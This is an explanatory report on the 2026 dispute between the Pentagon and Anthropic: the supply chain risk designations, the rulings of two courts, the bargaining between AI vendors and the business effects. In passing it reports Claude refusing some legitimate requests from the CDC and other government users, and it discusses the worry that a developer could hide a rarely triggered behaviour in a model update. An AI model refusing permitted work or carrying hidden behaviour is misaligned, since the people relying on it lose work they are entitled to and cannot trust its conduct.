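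Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave departments that relied on it, including the Pentagon, six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. He also barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As worded, the ban covered even work unrelated to the military.

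Michael then set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He argued that the risk had grown as Anthropic insisted on its terms, sought an "approval role" in operations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. On 3 March Hegseth made the formal determinations under both laws.

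The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the message "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's letter the same day.

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days and to write the ban into current and future contracts. Counting from that date, the deadline was 1 September. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, so the Pentagon missed the deadline, at least on its classified networks.

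### Refusals and control in the court record

The best-documented refusals happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought Anthropic had caused it maliciously or even carelessly.

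The D.C. Circuit gave refusals more weight, noting that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Public accounts describe only the CDC's case in any detail, and it is weak evidence about Claude on military networks because the Pentagon used a separate version, Claude Gov, with fewer restrictions.

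Michael's claim about an "approval role" for Anthropic in operations came from a meeting on 4 December 2025. He recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a red line. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to having to call a supplier during an attack.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted that the use was legal or that Claude could do the job. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use of Claude.

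Anthropic supplies a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, which installs it. Anthropic gave the court detailed evidence that once the model is installed, the company cannot see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The company has to train a new model to change Claude's behaviour, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test that model before anyone uses it. The government offered no evidence against this account and dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

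The government's remaining worry was that Anthropic might hide something in a future version of Claude. This worry has some basis, since testers can try only a limited number of prompts and a hidden behaviour might appear only in rare circumstances. But that applies to every developer's models, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" AI. It also conceded that the difference was a lack of trust in Anthropic.

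The government based its case against Anthropic on the company's restrictions and on the influence a developer has over its own model. Claude had not failed a safety evaluation. Hegseth did not describe it as unsafe or insecure at the February meeting, and the government did not claim that its audit of Anthropic's software had found tampering. The warnings about Grok did concern test results and security, but the Pentagon accepted that model.

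### Judge Lin's ruling on section 3252

Anthropic sued in California on 9 March. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and gave her final ruling on 27 August. She decided the case by summary judgment, which means she found no dispute about important facts that would need a trial to resolve.

Lin read section 3252 as a law about "covert acts or hacks", whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly and argued for them in contract talks. The government replied that a company so hostile in public might later turn to sabotage, but Lin found nothing to support that inference. She reasoned that many technology vendors could hide something in an update, and that a vendor does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms.

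Hegseth had also skipped a required step. He declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but neither the record nor his six identical notices to Congress discussed any. An obvious one was to follow ordinary purchasing rules to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had offered to help with that.

**Retaliation.** The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for their speech. Lin found that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that response. She relied partly on Hegseth's complaints about Anthropic's "arrogance" and "rhetoric". The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had said nothing in public.

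The government argued that Anthropic's refusal to change the contract was enough to justify the designation. This is a serious argument, because Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without the Pentagon punishing it. Lin answered that the restrictions had also existed for about two years without causing alarm, and that the private talks had stayed respectful. The government acted the day after Amodei's public statement. She also found that its conduct didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. Michael kept negotiating after the designation, and in April officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying the model.

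Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by labelling it a security risk without warning or a chance to reply. She thought advance notice would have helped because Anthropic could have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to deployed models.

The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with Anthropic, and asked Lin to assume that he had not meant it literally. She declined because he had never withdrawn it.

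MeriTalk reported that the judge's ruling permanently blocked the supply chain risk designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means. So even if Anthropic won completely, the military would not have to use Claude.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the government in the other case, criticised the decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to replace the supplier, which Lin allowed, but it is weaker evidence that the supplier is an adversary who might commit sabotage.

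### The D.C. Circuit's ruling on section 4713

Anthropic filed its challenge to the section 4713 designation on the same day as the California case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court compared the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of the order, in which the court already identified a refusal by Anthropic as what prompted the designation.

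At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor could justify the exclusion (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). Those two judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, formed the majority on 25 September, and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. Training changes how the product works, and the judges thought the law applied to that change whatever the supplier's reason for making it. They also cited Anthropic's ability to send the Pentagon new versions. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

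Henderson relied on a common rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. If a hotel forbids guests to "smash, burn or otherwise alter" the furniture, a guest who raises the seat of a desk chair has altered it, but few people would think he broke the rule. Henderson read "otherwise manipulate" the same way, to cover acts that resemble sabotage.

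| Question | Majority (Katsas and Rao) | Dissent (Henderson) |
|---|---|---|
| What does "manipulate" cover? | Changes to a product's design or operation, including restrictions added in training | Intentionally subversive or deceptive changes |
| What do "sabotage" and "maliciously" add? | They describe some of the risks but do not require bad intent for all of them | They show what kind of conduct the whole list covers |
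| Does the supplier's motive matter? | No | Yes |
| Whom does the law target? | Any supplier that could affect a product in these ways | Hostile actors, especially foreign states, and not a contractor openly enforcing its terms |

Both sides can find support in the wording. "Manipulate" can be neutral, as when an engineer manipulates a valve, and the list also includes "extract data", which a supplier can do without malice. But if "manipulate" covers every deliberate change to a product, it is hard to see why Congress listed sabotage and malicious functions separately.

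The majority also rejected Anthropic's other arguments:

- **Less intrusive measures.** Hegseth could choose a "clean break" over the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system. The judges doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary contract termination would have, and noted that its reported valuation had risen above $900 billion.
- **Fair procedure.** The Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic afterwards because it had a legitimate need for speed. The war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Anthropic later had a chance to respond, though it did not change the outcome.
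- **Free speech.** The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The judges found "no causal connection" with the company's advocacy, partly because the Pentagon had kept doing business with it through years of such advocacy.

The war is the majority's best evidence of urgency. Yet Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, a long time to rely on a product that supposedly posed an urgent risk. He could reasonably have feared that removing it immediately would do more harm than phasing it out, but if Claude could stay in use for months, giving Anthropic a few weeks' notice would probably have done little harm.

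### How both rulings can stand

The courts' readings of the two laws are compatible. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive on Anthropic's part, but held that section 4713, which is worded more broadly, does not require one. A company can therefore be a supply chain risk under section 4713 without being one under section 3252.

The two courts do disagree on the Constitution, though they judged substantially the same events. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the government had responded to a failed negotiation. Each ruling governs the designation before that court, and neither court has to follow the other. Lin's court is in the Ninth Circuit, where the government's appeal against her temporary order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided.

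In practice, the Pentagon needed only one designation to survive in court, and the one that did also reaches further into contractors' work. Lin's ruling still matters outside the military because she also ruled against the government-wide ban, and civilian agencies can buy Claude again.

### Rehearing and current status

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had let the Pentagon act without any prior process and despite direct evidence of retaliation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). No decision on the request appears to be public.

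Such requests rarely succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because the issues are new, one judge dissented and a court in California disagreed. The California ruling helps less than it might because Lin was interpreting a different statute, but the two courts do conflict on free speech.

The September ruling has probably not taken formal effect. A US appeals court's judgment takes effect when the court issues an order called a mandate, and a pending request for rehearing normally delays that order. This makes little difference to contractors, because the section 4713 designation has been in force since March and neither the April refusal nor the September ruling interrupted it. It would also stay in force during a rehearing, unless the court suspended it.

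### Whether any built-in safety limit would qualify

Suppose a company sells the Pentagon software that plans drone flights. The company designed it to reject any route within five kilometres of a civilian airport, to prevent collisions. The Pentagon now wants to fly a drone over a civilian airport that enemy troops have captured, but the software rejects the route.

On the majority's reading, this company could meet the definition of a supply chain risk because it shaped how the software operates and its limit denies a use that users want. Its good reason for the limit would not matter.

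Hegseth would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. He would struggle to justify an exclusion if the company agreed to remove the limit from the military version. If it refused, its position would be much like Anthropic's. Under the majority's reading, vendors therefore risk exclusion mainly when they keep a limit after the Pentagon has objected to it.

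A later court could limit the ruling to Anthropic's circumstances, which included repeated refusals, a dispute over a military operation and failed talks. But the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth's judgement about less intrusive measures, so the requirement to consider such measures may do little to restrain a future secretary.

Lawyers have suggested other hard cases. The National Law Review describes a software provider that can cut off customers who don't pay, and any developer that can send out updates. Both fit the majority's reading fairly well. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer give the example of a logistics company that will not send its staff into a war zone without protection. That example is weaker because section 4713 concerns information technology.

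The majority's definition of "manipulate" covers almost every AI developer. OpenAI says it controls its own safeguards, and xAI decides what goes into each new version of Grok. Either company could "manipulate" its model in this sense, and the Pentagon has chosen to work with both. Henderson warned that the government could use the power to exclude vendors against any contractor whose lawful restrictions it dislikes.

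The best practical argument for the majority's reading is that the military needs to know whether software will work in an emergency, and a well-meant limit can endanger a pilot as much as sabotage can. The government also argued in California that ordinary purchasing rules do not deal adequately with subcontractors, which matters because Claude reached classified networks inside other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this problem and that existing regulations appeared to cover it.

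President Trump's June memorandum requires government approval for major changes to a model, which is a narrower remedy than excluding a vendor. It addresses the risk of unwanted updates, but not restrictions that a model already has when the Pentagon buys it.

The majority's reading applies less clearly to a limit that exists only in a contract. Anthropic's red lines were contract terms that it could not enforce by technical means, yet the majority based its reading of "manipulate" on what the company had trained Claude to refuse. A promise not to use software for surveillance does not change the software. Michael had argued that restrictive terms alone were enough to make Anthropic a supply chain risk. Lin rejected that argument under section 3252. It would be tested under section 4713 if a developer supplied an unrestricted model but kept its contractual limits.

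## How unequal terms affect the AI industry

The Pentagon has accepted limits from some developers and refused them from others, so a company that insists on a limit can lose work to a rival that asks for less. Each company therefore has a reason to accept broader terms, even if it would prefer the whole industry to keep the limit. Anthropic's exclusion gave developers another reason, because the company risked losing other customers as well as its Pentagon contract.

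### The bargaining problem

The Pentagon is one buyer facing several developers whose models can do much of the same work. In comments to the Associated Press, published by Fortune (2026) two days before Anthropic's February deadline, Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that Meta, Google and xAI had been willing to accept the Pentagon's policy on lawful uses. He concluded that Anthropic's bargaining power was "limited".

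Suppose developers A and B make equally good models, and the Pentagon has work that would bring in $100 million a year in profit. Suppose also that a developer that keeps a red line gains $40 million a year, because some customers trust it more and some staff stay longer. If both developers make the same choice, they share the work equally. If only one drops its red line and accepts broad terms, it gets all the work.

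| | B keeps the red line | B accepts broad terms |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the red line** | A earns $90 million, B earns $90 million | A earns $40 million, B earns $100 million |
| **A accepts broad terms** | A earns $100 million, B earns $40 million | A earns $50 million, B earns $50 million |

Vendor A earns $10 million more by accepting broad terms, whatever vendor B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore accept and earn $50 million each, although each would have earned $90 million if both had kept the red line.

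Both companies would keep the red line if it were worth more than $50 million a year to each of them. If the Pentagon also imposed a $30 million penalty on a company that held out alone, that threshold would rise to $80 million for a company whose rival had already accepted.

A developer with purely commercial aims generally keeps a red line when it expects the gain in trust, staff and other business to outweigh the lost contract and any penalty. A developer's leaders may also keep one on principle and accept a loss. Anthropic's founders are unusually free to do this. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, they jointly control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force them to drop their red lines.

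AI models are not perfect substitutes for one another, and Anthropic had some bargaining power while Claude was the only leading chatbot on classified networks. Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, described the moment when defence leaders realised how much they depended on the company (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*). But this advantage could last only until rivals' models reached the same networks.

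### What the contract was worth

Anthropic's 2025 agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one unnamed source, that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the agreement could have supplied at most about 0.15% of its revenue.

The contract mattered more to Anthropic when the company signed it, because its revenue was much smaller then. Revenue was $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, equivalent to $5.6 billion a year, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Crypto News Navigator put annual revenue at more than $19 billion around the time of the designation, and HeadTopics' *Anthropic Raises $81 Billion in Record IPO, Closes First Day at $97.17* gives an annualised figure of $81 billion for the end of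 October 2026. The last two sources are weak, but even large errors in their figures would not change the trend.

| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue | $100 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | 1.8% |
| March 2026 | $19 billion | 0.5% |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion | 0.15% |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% |

The agreement's ceiling is an imperfect measure of how much military business Anthropic could lose. The Pentagon initially committed only about $2 million under the agreement, but it also paid for Claude through other companies' products. Anthropic told a court in March that it expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts. That would be only about 0.2% of its revenue at the July rate.

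For a company of Anthropic's size, the designation's effect on contractors and other customers was a much larger threat than losing the contract. Losing a contract could matter more to a start-up such as Reflection, which has less other business to rely on.

### Anthropic's claim of billions in lost business

Anthropic's estimates of the wider damage come from statements that three executives filed with its lawsuit in March. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* (2026), which republishes a Reuters report, lists the main figures, all of which are the company's own.

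Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". His estimate allowed for the chance that customers would interpret the ban as broadly as possible. He thought Anthropic could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other companies that depend on the Pentagon.

Paul Smith, Anthropic's chief commercial officer, said a partner had replaced Claude with a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in future sales. He said the dispute had also disrupted negotiations worth about $180 million with financial institutions. A customer had paused a $15 million contract, and a financial technology company had halved a $10 million contract, blaming the "situation" with the Pentagon.

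If these deals don't overlap, they add up to about $300 million, and much of that was business that Anthropic had not yet won or might still recover. The estimate of billions therefore depends on many other customers also pulling back. Smith said more than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with doubts. The company's lawyer gave the same figure in court the day after the lawsuit was filed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. Customers with doubts may not all leave, and no independent count of cancellations is public.

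Anthropic nevertheless grew quickly. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) gives its revenue as $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, 47% more than in the second. These figures do not disprove the company's claim, because it might have grown faster without the dispute. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal 9% of its nine-month revenue and could easily be missed amid such fast growth.

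Growth slowed considerably in the third quarter, from 144% in the second, HeadTopics reported. thezvi blames the slowdown on unpopular models, stronger competition, customers' concerns about data retention and possibly the season.

Rao looks to have been wrong when he warned that the government's actions could undermine investors' confidence and make it more expensive to raise money. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

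Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon were among the companies that privately invested another $26 billion in Anthropic, Israel National News reported. The designation did not deter these four, which all have agreements with the Pentagon for its classified networks, directly or through a subsidiary.

The damage may have been smaller than Rao feared, in part because the government's measures did not stay in place as his forecast assumed. Judge Lin temporarily blocked them less than three weeks after the lawsuit, and the Justice Department told her court that one of the designations was much narrower than Hegseth's original announcement. Anthropic still says it has lost billions, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026) points out that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded damages.

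The company also warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Nolan (2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) adds that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Companies preparing to sell shares list many things that could go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence that many customers are doing either.

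Anthropic may also have gained customers by refusing the Pentagon's terms. On 28 February, the day after the talks collapsed, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, according to LightSource. This supports the idea that some people reward a company for keeping to its limits. But free downloads bring in little money, and much of Anthropic's revenue comes from software developers, so the dispute probably explains only a small part of its growth.

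### Rivals accepting broader terms

Developers began to loosen their rules on military work before February 2026. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in 2024, and Google dropped its ban on weapons in 2025. Hegseth demanded terms allowing any lawful use in January 2026, and xAI agreed to them before the deadline given to Anthropic.

After the break, OpenAI signed its classified amendment within hours, and Google signed in April. The Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group of companies in May, all for "lawful operational use".

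This trend began with the Pentagon's demand for broader terms, which came before the dispute and led both to Anthropic's refusal and to its rivals' acceptance. The dispute probably sped up OpenAI's deal, which Altman called rushed. The designation also showed other companies what could happen if they refused, but none of them appears to have said publicly that this influenced its decision.

The Information (2026) noted that Google's plan to supply the Pentagon with a tool for building AI agents became public on 10 March, one day after Anthropic sued. The timing alone does not show that the lawsuit prompted the plan. Companies rarely negotiate such a deal in a day, so Google was probably working on it before Anthropic sued.

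Accepting the terms did not guarantee that a company would get work on classified networks. Daniels named Meta as one of the willing companies, but the Pentagon did not include it in the May announcement.

### Rivals asking for the same limits

There is little public evidence that OpenAI or Google asked the Pentagon for contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons before its dispute with Anthropic. On 26 February, the day before Anthropic's deadline, Altman told OpenAI's staff that he wanted the same guardrails as Anthropic. Two days later OpenAI announced red lines on Anthropic's two concerns, surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on high-stakes automated decisions. Google's April agreement reportedly also mentions surveillance and autonomous weapons.

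Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon probably caused much of this. Within days, OpenAI took up the two subjects that Anthropic had made famous, while its own employees were asking for the same limits. OpenAI also had a strong bargaining position because the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic, its main classified supplier, and officials considered Grok less reliable than Claude.

The limits OpenAI and Google obtained appear weaker than those Anthropic wanted, but they are stronger than those in a contract that refers only to the law. Anthropic lost its own contract, but its refusal may have improved its competitors' contracts.

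### Protests by staff

Google's staff had forced the company to give up Project Maven in 2018, but it later rebuilt its ties with the Pentagon.

Several protests followed in 2026:

- **February:** employees at Google and OpenAI signed a petition asking their companies to keep Anthropic's red lines.
- **March:** AI researchers from the two companies filed a brief in support of Anthropic, The Information reported.
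- **March:** Caitlin Kalinowski, the head of OpenAI's robotics team, left because she disagreed with its agreement for classified networks, according to 72news.ru's *Бывший министр армии США стал советником в OpenAI* (2026), a Russian news article.
- **April:** nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the company's classified deal.

The dispute directly caused the petition and the brief, since both concerned Anthropic's position. Kalinowski and the Google employees were objecting to their own companies' contracts and might have protested without the dispute, although it had made the terms of military AI contracts front-page news.

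The protests had limited effects. OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance in early March, but critics outside the company were also demanding it. Google kept its agreement, unlike in 2018. Losing a senior employee harms a developer, but one resignation does not show that OpenAI had trouble keeping or recruiting staff. There are no public figures on whether Anthropic gained recruits by refusing the Pentagon's terms.

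### Contractors replacing Claude

Before the dispute, government bodies and their suppliers were adopting Claude quickly. Anthropic told the court that its annualised revenue from public-sector customers had quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026.

Contractors had some warning. In February a senior Pentagon official told Axios that Hegseth was close to making the military's suppliers cut ties with Anthropic, as Fortune (2026) reported. The official expected disentangling Claude to be extremely difficult.

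The designation required defence contractors to certify that they do not use Claude on Pentagon projects, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. They could still use Claude in work for other customers, as Anthropic stressed in a March statement.

Some customers did more than the designation required. It was made under a military procurement law, and the partner that switched to a rival at the Food and Drug Administration was working for a civilian agency, so it did not have to switch. The partner may have been responding to Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology.

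A contractor can also have practical reasons to drop Claude completely. Suppose it uses Claude in 40 teams, and six of them do military work. It could remove Claude from those six and check that nobody else uses it on a Pentagon project, but moving all 40 teams to another model may be simpler. In November, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advised contractors, including those outside the United States, to make sure they know how Anthropic's products fit into their work.

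The dispute clearly caused some of these replacements, because the requirement to certify did not exist before it. How many it caused is much less certain, because most of the detailed examples come from Anthropic, which had a legal interest in showing serious harm.

Other technology companies worried about the precedent. Crypto News Navigator reported that an industry council whose members include NVIDIA, Amazon and Apple wrote to Hegseth around the time of the designation. The council objected to using a supply chain risk designation "in response to a procurement dispute" and warned that the government could lose access to the best products as a result. Its members were also protecting themselves, since many sell to the government and Amazon sells Claude through its cloud.

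### The case for several suppliers and uniform terms

Michael sees the broader terms as protection against dependence on one company's policy. In March he said on CNBC that Claude had built-in policy preferences that could "pollute" the military's supply chain and leave troops with ineffective equipment, according to Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon’s supply chain, a top official says* (2026). In May he called it irresponsible to rely on a single AI partner, according to Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’*.

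According to Freedom Bunker, he told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, that the company was still "definitely" a supply chain risk because the Pentagon's suppliers could not use its models to develop weapons.

The argument for uniform terms is strong, because a developer's policy can affect companies that never negotiated with it. If a manufacturer uses a model to help design a missile and the developer then prohibits weapons work, the manufacturer has to change its tools mid-project. Uniform terms prevent this and let suppliers compete on quality and price without bargaining over permitted uses. The Pentagon's slow departure from Claude also shows that its dependence was a problem.

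The Pentagon can have several suppliers without requiring them all to accept the same terms. With eight suppliers that set different limits, it could still give each task to a company that permits it. Excluding Anthropic also removed a model that the military had found useful. The case for uniform terms is strongest in an emergency, when nobody has time to check which company permits which task, and weakest for planned work such as designing equipment.

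The government is divided over how to treat Anthropic. In early September the Pentagon reaffirmed its exclusion of the company despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). After the November listing, Trump said he had "a lot of respect" for Amodei (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'Bigger Than Industrial Revolution'*). The penalty for keeping a red line therefore depends partly on which officials are in charge, which makes it hard for a developer to predict.

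### Claude's continued use after the break

CNBC reported that the Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately and kept using it in the war with Iran. Tech Times, citing Bloomberg, says the Pentagon began formal tests of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI three days after the designation, to find out which ones 25 of its "power users" preferred. The Pentagon had therefore excluded its main supplier before choosing a replacement.

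In mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows away from Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) quoted it as saying it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". In September Michael gave a figure of 90%, which Constantin (2026) also reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. Both figures come from the Pentagon, but the 90% covers only classified work, so they may not measure the same thing.

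Anthropic's lawyers cited the continued work as evidence against the designation. The D.C. Circuit was not persuaded and described the government's dealings with the company after the designation as limited. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers that description hard to reconcile with the facts.

In November, CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all. He said it was not doing so for "war activities", supply chain work or anything that Anthropic refuses to allow, Freedom Bunker reported. His answer does not rule out other uses, such as research or defence against hackers. Michael had already said in May that the government was handling Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software vulnerabilities, as a separate matter.

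If the Pentagon still uses Claude for some tasks, it is dividing work between models according to what each developer allows. That would weaken the argument that it needs the same terms from every developer.

### Setting terms by rule

If the law imposed the same limit on developers A and B, neither could win the other's work by dropping it. The law could instead require both to accept every lawful use, which would also treat them equally but would end the bargaining in the government's favour.

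In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered standard "any lawful use" wording for Pentagon AI contracts, but it is unclear how many now contain it. The published parts of OpenAI's agreement combine such wording with extra limits, so a standard clause does not necessarily give vendors equal terms. A future secretary could also withdraw the order without asking Congress.

A law would last longer and could set limits that no company or secretary could waive. OpenAI supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, but on 26 November Broadband Breakfast was still asking which uses it wanted Congress to cover. The bipartisan Senate bill from October would give Congress more information about large AI contractors, but its voluntary guidance would not stop one company from accepting broader terms than another.

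The annual defence authorization act, which sets Pentagon policy, would be a natural place for Congress to put binding limits, such as a ban on certain kinds of surveillance or a requirement of human approval for particular weapons. No such limit on AI models appears to have become law by late November 2026.

**Government-wide purchasing clauses.** Two standard clauses, FAR 52.204-29 and 52.204-30, already apply supply chain exclusions to federal contracts, including those of civilian agencies. They cover which products contractors must avoid but do not set terms for using AI. A similar clause could set the same AI terms for all agencies, but those terms would suit some agencies badly. A tax office does not need permission to select military targets, and an intelligence agency may have lawful reasons to analyse data that a health agency should not access.

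Developers could also face the same tests before selling to the government. Broadband Breakfast reported that a June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary testing run by the NSA, and that OpenAI backs federal tests of advanced models. Shared tests would make it easier to compare Grok with Claude or ChatGPT, but they would not determine what the military may do with a model that passes.

Constantin notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes defence entirely. A European defence ministry that wants limits on a developer's model must therefore find them in other laws, its own policy or the contract.
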